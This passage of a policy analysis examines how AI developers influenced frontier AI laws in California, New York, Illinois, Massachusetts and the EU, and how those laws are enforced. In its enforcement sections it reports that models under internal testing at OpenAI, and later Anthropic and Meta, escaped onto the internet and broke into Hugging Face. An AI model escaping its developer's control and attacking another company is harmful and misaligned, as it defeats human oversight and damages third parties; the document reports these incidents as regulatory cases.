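Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Anthropic had endorsed the new bill, and New York and Illinois soon enacted laws on the same model. Developers' cooperation after the veto therefore helped produce legislation. But later legislators have treated SB 53, a modest law, both as a base to build on and as a reason to go no further.

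### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, review it every year and follow it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, escaping its developer's control, or committing a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the definition excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in a similar form.

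Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue.

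SB 53 left out most of what had made SB 1047 strict. It does not ban releasing unreasonably dangerous models or require a shutdown capability or an annual audit. It places duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered computing providers and auditors, as the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. Its penalties are also much smaller. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. But SB 53 is broader in one respect, because the state can fine a company for ignoring its own framework even if no harm follows.

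SB 53 is close to the design that Anthropic proposed in July 2024, in which companies would write their own protocols and face penalties for ignoring or lying about them. It also matches three requests that Anthropic made in 2024 and legislators then refused: 15 days for incident reports, narrower whistleblower protection and no required checks on cloud customers. Anthropic's influence may not explain the match, because several other people and companies also wanted a lighter law, including the governor who had to sign it.

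### Who shaped the text

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of academics and industry experts to advise on frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li, one of its leaders, had opposed SB 1047. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at first contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. He added the requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents after the group issued its final report in June 2025. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill as a way to carry out the group's advice to trust developers but verify what they tell the public. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on his own advisers' report, so the group may have helped SB 53 at least as much as any company did.

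Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, the first large AI company to do so, KQED reported. By then legislators had removed an outside audit requirement that an Assembly committee had added. In the post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei says Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill, and that Wiener weakened the bill to win another large company's neutrality. The post does not name the other company or include the draft, so outsiders cannot check how much stronger the draft was.

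In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements once it signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane argued that national bodies can run tests that need sensitive information and security expertise, which a state cannot. That is true, but SB 53 does not ask California to test anything, and a developer could sign an agreement without keeping it. The final law grants a small part of OpenAI's request by letting the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reports.

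OpenAI's letter also urged California to exempt smaller developers from duties that larger companies could bear more easily. This counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted state law to hold back rivals. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it. Google preferred a light federal framework that would override state laws.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The signed law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify, and neither would the contractors' staff whom SB 1047 would have protected. A whistleblower who sues can obtain only an injunction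 and legal fees, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025).

It is unclear who asked for the narrower wording. Anthropic had wanted less whistleblower protection in SB 1047, but that does not show it asked for this in 2025. In July 2026 a Massachusetts senator proposed almost the same definition for that state's bill, in an amendment published as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

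### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The vote was 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Trade associations representing Google, Meta and other companies opposed the bill, and Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, criticised it.

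New York governors can demand changes to a bill that has already passed. The governor signs the original in return for legislators' promise to pass a second bill amending it, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its whole text with the text of California's law. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* compared the two versions in December 2025, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described the compromise that followed.

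| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's first proposal | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that spent over $100 million on training compute | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including some cases before any harm | 15 days, only after an incident has definitely happened | 72 hours, including when the developer reasonably believes an incident has happened |
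| Safety plans | Required | Explain how the developer will "approach" risks | Explain in detail how the developer will "handle" risks |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company can train a powerful model on investors' money before it earns much revenue. The original bill would have covered such a company, but the revenue test exempts it from the final law's heaviest duties. Legislators had intended a clause on distilled models to cover companies such as DeepSeek, but Hochul's first proposal left it out.

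Hochul went further than some of the industry had asked. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the local technology trade group, preferred parts of RAISE's wording to SB 53's, but OpenAI pressed Hochul to match California's law, according to the legal news site Terms.Law (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes Hochul's more moderate approach to technology companies' aggressive arguments. Hochul's own explanation, reported by the privacy association IAPP, was that the agreement created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". One of Lapowsky's sources suspected that an industry super PAC had frightened her, but called this a gut reaction.

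Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California for reducing conflicts between state rules. But large developers serving Californians already had to follow SB 53 wherever they were based, so copying it in New York would have added little beyond a second attorney general who could punish them. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between Hochul's first proposal and a veto.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, said the final agreement proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not the ceiling some companies claimed it was. The *New York Law Journal* concluded that the signed law goes no further than California's in substance. Bores is right about incident reports and the new state office that will oversee the law, but the journal is right about the most important difference, which was preventing the release of dangerous models.

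RAISE is the best example so far of a rule moving toward what the industry wanted. Large majorities had passed a written text, which provides the baseline for Carpenter and Moss's test that SB 1047 lacked. Nearly every major change to that text weakened it. It is less certain that the industry caused these changes, because a governor can want uniform rules without any company asking for them. SB 53 made the changes easier by giving Hochul a finished alternative that at least one frontier developer had endorsed. But if she would otherwise have vetoed RAISE, SB 53 may also have helped it become law.

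Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

### Illinois adds an annual audit

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Anthropic worked behind the scenes to change or kill it, according to Gizmodo.

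Both companies supported another bill, SB 315, by the time it moved through the legislature in May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions and thresholds closely follow California's and New York's. The law adds a yearly audit by an independent third party and bars Illinois cities from making their own AI rules. Most of it takes effect in 2027, but developers do not need an audit until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

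TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Capitol News Illinois reported. That concern is reasonable for judging whether a model is safe, but the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company has followed its own framework and made the required disclosures. An auditor could find that a company fully complied with an inadequate framework.

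Sources disagree about whether New York required audits before Illinois did. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York passed a similar requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The Springfield Business Journal says New York requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law. Either way, Illinois was the first state to require an audit every year.

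Amodei believes that Anthropic played a key role in passing what he calls the strongest such law in the country. Anthropic supported SB 315 and opposed the liability shield. But the House passed SB 315 unanimously and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald, so the bill probably had votes to spare. Local reports name Anthropic as a supporter alongside OpenAI and do not single it out. A stronger claim would need evidence that the audit clause was in danger and that Anthropic saved it.

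The contrast with New York gives some support to Amodei's broader theory. Hochul replaced the strict version in New York, which no leading developer had defended, while the audit in Illinois had the backing of two leading developers and survived TechNet's opposition. But if one company's position was decisive, it may have been OpenAI's, because by Amodei's own account, Anthropic's support for SB 53 had not been enough until another large company stopped opposing it.

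### Massachusetts and the other states

According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), Amodei's post was a reply to Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who had written that Anthropic must now accept being judged by its actions. Amodei answered that SB 53 had allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement that outside evaluators assess leading developers' models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The evaluators would judge the danger for themselves, regardless of the developer's framework. Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". *Anthropic Employees Donate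 Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports that the company's employees gave that money to candidates and committees while legislators considered the rules.

However, the process in Massachusetts began eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, when Senator Barry Finegold filed *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025). The new requirement is not yet law. It is part of an economic development bill whose House version does not include it, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

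PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that OpenAI opposes the Massachusetts bill and asked legislators to follow Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart every few months. OpenAI argues that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Such delays could be a real drawback, and legislators could reduce them by allowing models to be released during a review.

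OpenAI wants states to adopt similar laws that Congress could later turn into a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic wants each state to go further than the last. OpenAI pressed New York to match California in 2025 and Massachusetts to match Illinois in 2026. Once Illinois had enacted an audit requirement, the standard OpenAI defended included one. This is the best evidence that a modest law can lead to stronger ones even when a large developer wants uniformity.

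For the other four states, the claim depends mostly on Amodei's word, since he names no bills and does not say what Anthropic did there. Pushing for a bill also does not ensure that it passes. Florida's House refused to advance an AI proposal in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Utah passed a law that year requiring developers to embed data in digital content showing whether AI made it, but that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

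### Enforcement, and whether the laws matter

In February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the extra safeguards that the model's risk rating required. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), OpenAI argued that the safeguards applied only to models with a kind of autonomy that this one lacked, but conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

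The dispute showed that a company that writes the rule can escape a penalty by writing it vaguely, and that a precise promise creates more legal risk than a loose one. SB 53 does make a promise harder to drop. Anthropic says that under the law companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). A company can still weaken its framework openly if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

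Some critics think such laws are too weak to matter. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* argues that RAISE does too little to prevent catastrophe while protecting corporate interests, and calls for mandatory independent assessments. Amodei replies that Anthropic always described SB 53 as a beginning. Anthropic has since acted on this, and its representative Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting are "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

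The events of summer 2026 support the critics. Amodei had defended transparency laws as a way to gather evidence for stricter ones, and incident reports should have supplied much of that evidence. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after. None of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned about them because the companies disclosed them voluntarily.

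In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. In September it endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813 on independent risk assessments, Nair (2026) reported. OpenAI had earlier wanted to satisfy California's requirements by signing agreements written by others, but was now asking the state for stricter rules. With SB 53 in place, OpenAI and the legislature had a statute to amend, which is roughly what the law's supporters had promised. But the push to amend it followed a security failure that the law had not required anyone to report.

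## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most others alone. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a final text.

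General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether the high-risk duties should apply to a model's developer or only to the business that used it for a high-risk purpose. Journalists and campaigners have since obtained many of the developers' requests to legislators, often through freedom-of-information laws, so anyone can compare them with what the EU enacted.

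### OpenAI's 2022 paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, quotes the official record of the employees' concern "that general purpose AI systems would be included as high-risk systems". A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with more specific requests.

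OpenAI mainly argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company wanted legislators to scrap an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It argued that a separate duty to label AI output was enough. It also wanted to make safety updates without waiting for a lengthy official assessment, and to keep some modest uses, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check, off the high-risk list.

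OpenAI got much of what it asked for. Parliament's June 2023 version left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. It created a separate category with fewer duties for "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this change. Legislators also added an exemption for systems that only help people make decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The final 2024 Act kept separate rules for general-purpose models, and it lets companies judge whether a system on the high-risk list poses a significant risk.

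Some of these requests made the law more workable. A chatbot that drafts a job advert for a manager to edit is much less dangerous than one that rejects applicants, and a developer that finds a security hole should be able to fix it at once. A separate category also made sense, since the high-risk duties were designed for products with a known purpose. But the change moved duties from developers to their customers, who know less about a model's training and have fewer ways to test it. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same shift, so OpenAI's paper was at most one cause of it.

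By the time TIME revealed the paper, Altman's public statements had made it look worse. In May 2023 he told the US Congress that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away". That same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat.

The two positions can be consistent. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony, and a company can favour licences for a few very powerful models while opposing a high-risk label for every general-purpose one. However, Altman asked for strict rules in the United States, which was not close to passing any, while OpenAI sought lighter ones in the EU, where a law was on its way. In the paper, OpenAI also described its own safeguards as "industry-leading" and suggested that these should keep its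 models out of the high-risk class. Leufer complained that companies boast about their safety work but refuse when legislators offer to make it a legal minimum. Yew and Judge describe this use of voluntary safety measures to resist binding law.

### The fight over foundation models

Parliament's June 2023 text would have required developers of foundation models to account for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have required developers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a joint text in private.

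Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) collects requests that companies sent to member states during these talks. The group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so the documents it publishes are stronger evidence than the conclusions it draws from them. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when customers used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the format the negotiators used, with the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's wording in three columns and Meta's preferred wording in a fourth.

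Companies also met EU officials and legislators far more often than civil society groups did. By the autumn of 2023, senior Commission officials had reported 97 meetings on AI that year, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Members of the European Parliament held 185 of their 277 meetings on AI with industry. These counts measure access and do not prove influence.

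In October the negotiators were moving toward a tiered system, with outside vetting and independent audits for the most capable models. Microsoft seems to have known about the plan early. Four days before the press reported it, the company sent governments a new paper accepting rules for the most capable models only. Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier, which it compared to regulating the details of how a car is built instead of crash-testing the finished vehicle.

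France, Germany and Italy then turned against binding rules for foundation models. In November they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would carry no sanctions at first. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three governments' resistance, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned that the reversal could jeopardise the entire Act.

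Taylor Wessing attributed the reversal to pressure from domestic AI companies. The two most important were Mistral, a French developer founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha, a German one. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs. He had said "we need more regulation" while in office, but as an adviser to Mistral he wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024).

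Aleph Alpha held 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, it insisted that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves, and the German government took up the same argument. In France, the founder of another startup, Dust, dined with President Emmanuel Macron and representatives of Mistral. He wrote afterwards that he had been able to "say something one week" and hear the state announce a policy based on it the next.

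That testimony is unusually direct, but like Olney's railroad letter, it is still one man's belief about his own influence. The governments also had their own motive, because they wanted an AI industry that could compete with American companies. German officials had been looking since April for ways to make their economy ministry more visible in AI.

After 36 hours of talks in December, the negotiators agreed on two tiers of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model usually falls into this second tier if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can amend that threshold as the technology changes, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk, as Taylor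 Wessing explains. The negotiators dropped most of Parliament's other proposals, including checks on fundamental rights.

| Request in 2023 | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses (Google) | Basic duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk, whatever the use | Mostly refused |
| Rely on codes of conduct, at first without sanctions (France, Germany, Italy) | Binding duties with fines, and a voluntary code as one way to comply | Mostly refused |
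| Delete disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft, Meta) | Public summary of training content | Refused |
| Delete references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Developers must test models with systemic risk but need not use outsiders | Granted |
| Exempt models that are not on the market (Microsoft) | Exemption for research and testing before release | Largely granted |

The compute threshold, which developers can check before training, made the law more workable. Dropping outside vetting and rights checks removed protection, and the documents contain little technical argument for dropping either. Parliament's text provides a written baseline for measuring these changes, but a weaker one than New York's RAISE Act, which both chambers had passed, because Parliament's text was one side's opening position in a negotiation. Some retreat from it was likely even without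 lobbying.

The outcome does not fit the theory that leading developers write rules to shut out rivals. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two small challengers, helped obtain a law whose heaviest duties fell on the market leader. Corporate Europe Observatory noted in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded the threshold for those duties. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's chief executive said it was "fine".

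Large American companies may still have benefited from the startups' campaign. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that the American companies' lobbying faded toward the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. Bertuzzi only asked whether the two companies were already discussing the deal during the negotiations. Mistral also had its own obvious reason to oppose the rules.

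### Writing the code of practice

The Act describes developers' duties in broad terms. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), for example, requires developers to evaluate their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art". The EU left the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

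Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, starting in September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. In a private meeting, Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but developers had better access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that the Commission's AI Office invited developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Nearly half of those invited were American companies.

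About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops, and sources told the investigators that these organisations never received the promised minutes. They took part mainly in large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and others voted on which to ask. They could not unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, when officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

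Some separate meetings were reasonable because developers knew things the drafters needed to know, such as which tests are feasible and how long they take. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. But withholding the minutes prevented outsiders from checking what developers told the drafters. Small organisations with one or two people covering the whole process also had little time to study each draft. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts this kind of exhaustion.

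The investigators also found that all three consultancies supporting the AI Office had business ties to large developers. Microsoft, for example, gave Wavestone, one of the three, a partner award in late 2024. The consultancies' work included summarising comments for the drafters, and bias in those summaries would be hard to detect. The investigators found no summary that a consultancy had distorted, and a public management professor told them that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

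When the investigators published their findings in April 2025, the European Commission and the AI Office had not answered their questions. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes the code as the work of "independent experts in a multi-stakeholder process". This is accurate about who wrote the text but does not explain why one group of stakeholders had separate meetings.

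### What changed between the drafts

Several passages in the code's third draft (March 2025) are closer to the companies' requests than they were in the second (December 2024). *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, sets out many of the objections to the second draft.

| Subject | Second draft | Companies' request | Later text |
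|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | Make it optional | Optional in the third draft; not among the final code's four compulsory risks |
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright "due diligence" | Require only "reasonable efforts" | "Reasonable efforts" in the third draft; no separate measure in the final code |
| Outside evaluation | Compulsory | Do not make it compulsory | Still required in the final code, with exceptions |

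The copyright change most closely matches what industry requested. The request in the industry paper was for "reasonable efforts", and the third draft used those words. The request had some merit, because a developer that acquires a dataset of billions of files cannot check who owns each one. But authors rarely know whether a developer has used their work, so they would struggle to show that its efforts were unreasonable. The final code went further and dropped the measure on third-party datasets. EPRS (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists five remaining copyright measures, including a promise to respect website owners' objections when collecting data online.

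Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their requests on discrimination, which suggests that they coordinated. The industry paper argued that the code should concentrate on risks that developers can reduce in the model itself. Biased training data can affect every employer that uses a model, although an employer's use of the model also affects whether it discriminates. The change removed a duty without adding another measure to serve the same purpose.

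Meta and Google said the code went beyond the Act, while ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act accused the drafters of weakening it. The Act does not require outside evaluation, as the companies said, but its definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to fundamental rights, so the members of Parliament were right about discrimination.

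The industry paper also contained some useful detail, such as a suggestion that developers report a model's size in broad bands. Exact figures could reveal trade secrets, while bands would still let regulators tell large models from small ones. Companies could also lose, as they did on outside evaluation. The surviving rule requires developers of the most advanced models to use independent evaluators unless a model closely resembles one already shown to be safe, or they search and cannot find a qualified evaluator.

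### Who signed

Because the code was voluntary and the Commission wanted companies to sign it, they had bargaining power that they had lacked over the Act. In February 2025, months before the text was final, Meta said it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society representative told the investigators. The investigators also heard that the drafters would concede just enough to get the signatures.

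In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that by June the Commission was meeting one-to-one with a few leading American companies and showing them the latest text before anyone else. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works on AI policy at the non-profit The Future Society. They argued that the Commission was giving in needlessly, because it could make the code the official measure of compliance even if no company signed it.

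The US government also applied pressure. In April its mission to the EU called the code excessively burdensome, and the Trump administration had already threatened tariffs against governments that fined American technology companies. The concessions are therefore harder to attribute to the companies' arguments alone, although the investigators say the companies had also encouraged the US government to intervene.

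The final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it follows the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Softening the text may have helped persuade Google to sign, but it did not persuade Meta, and the weaker wording left the public worse off.

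### The Digital Omnibus

Companies then asked for more time. In July 2025 the Commission said it would not delay the Act, IAPP reported, but on 19 November it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The part that amends the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The main change is a delay to the duties on high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, including those that employers, schools and lenders use, the duties were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into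 Force* (2026) therefore warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the November proposal with what companies had asked for. Meta wanted the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the Act. CCIA and DigitalEurope, trade associations for large technology companies, wanted a delay until at least 12 months after technical standards or other guidance became available. Google asked for wider permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. The adopted law grants part of this request by extending the legal basis for some bias detection, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

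The digital industry spent heavily on EU lobbying while making these requests. The two groups put its annual spending at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021. Spending therefore rose by more than half in about four years. The totals cover all digital laws and many companies that do not build AI models, so they do not measure what frontier developers spent on the AI Act.

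There were also practical reasons to wait. The high-risk rules rely on technical standards that tell a company, for example, how to measure accuracy or document its data, and these were not ready. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay was meant to allow time to finish the standards and guidelines and set up the national authorities. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point for enforcement, though the deadline had been the previous August.

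Companies help write those standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that civil society held only 9% of the seats on the committee responsible, and accused large technology companies of promoting international standards that often conflict with the Act. Its complaint is about the standards' content. Showing that companies caused the delay and then used it as an argument would require different evidence, such as records of members stalling votes.

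Political pressure also favored a delay. The Trump administration wanted the EU to hold back, the Commission had made competitiveness a priority, and far-right parties in Parliament supported the proposal. Developers asked for a delay and got one, but with so many other causes, it might have happened without their requests.

This stage allowed time to finish the standards but added little workable detail, and it suspended important protections. The effect is worse because developers had argued in 2022 and 2023 that the law should regulate risky uses of AI more than the models behind them, and legislators largely agreed. The EU has now postponed many of the rules on those uses. If an AI system wrongly rejects someone for a job in 2027, the employer's duties may not have started, and the model's developer may never have had to test for discrimination.

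The developers' own duties remained in place, however. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposed delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and the adopted amendment gave the office a larger role in enforcement. Meta therefore did not get the pause it had requested on the rules where a pause would have helped frontier developers most.

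### How the EU enforces the model rules

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish violations until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a company to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the most that California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

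The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about testing and safety. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In September a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

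Staffing may limit how far the office can use these powers. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new enforcement team at 38 people, while Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team will depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

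That break-in and a similar incident involving Anthropic have become the first test of the law. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

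Some lawyers think the Act does not cover incidents during testing, because it exempts research and testing before release. Microsoft had asked for such an exemption in 2023, though universities also had good reason to want one. The AI Office can cite Article 55 in response, which requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same gap that kept California's law from applying to the summer's incidents, and the Commission could fine a developer for a flawed safety report but not for a model that attacks another company during a test.

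## US federal rules: overriding state laws, the White House accord and Anthropic's draft bill

The United States has no counterpart to the EU AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have written the main American rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Since 2025, the biggest federal dispute has been whether Congress should override such laws and what it should replace them with.

### The attempts to override state laws

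In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating any federal rules to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise among Republicans had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to drop it.

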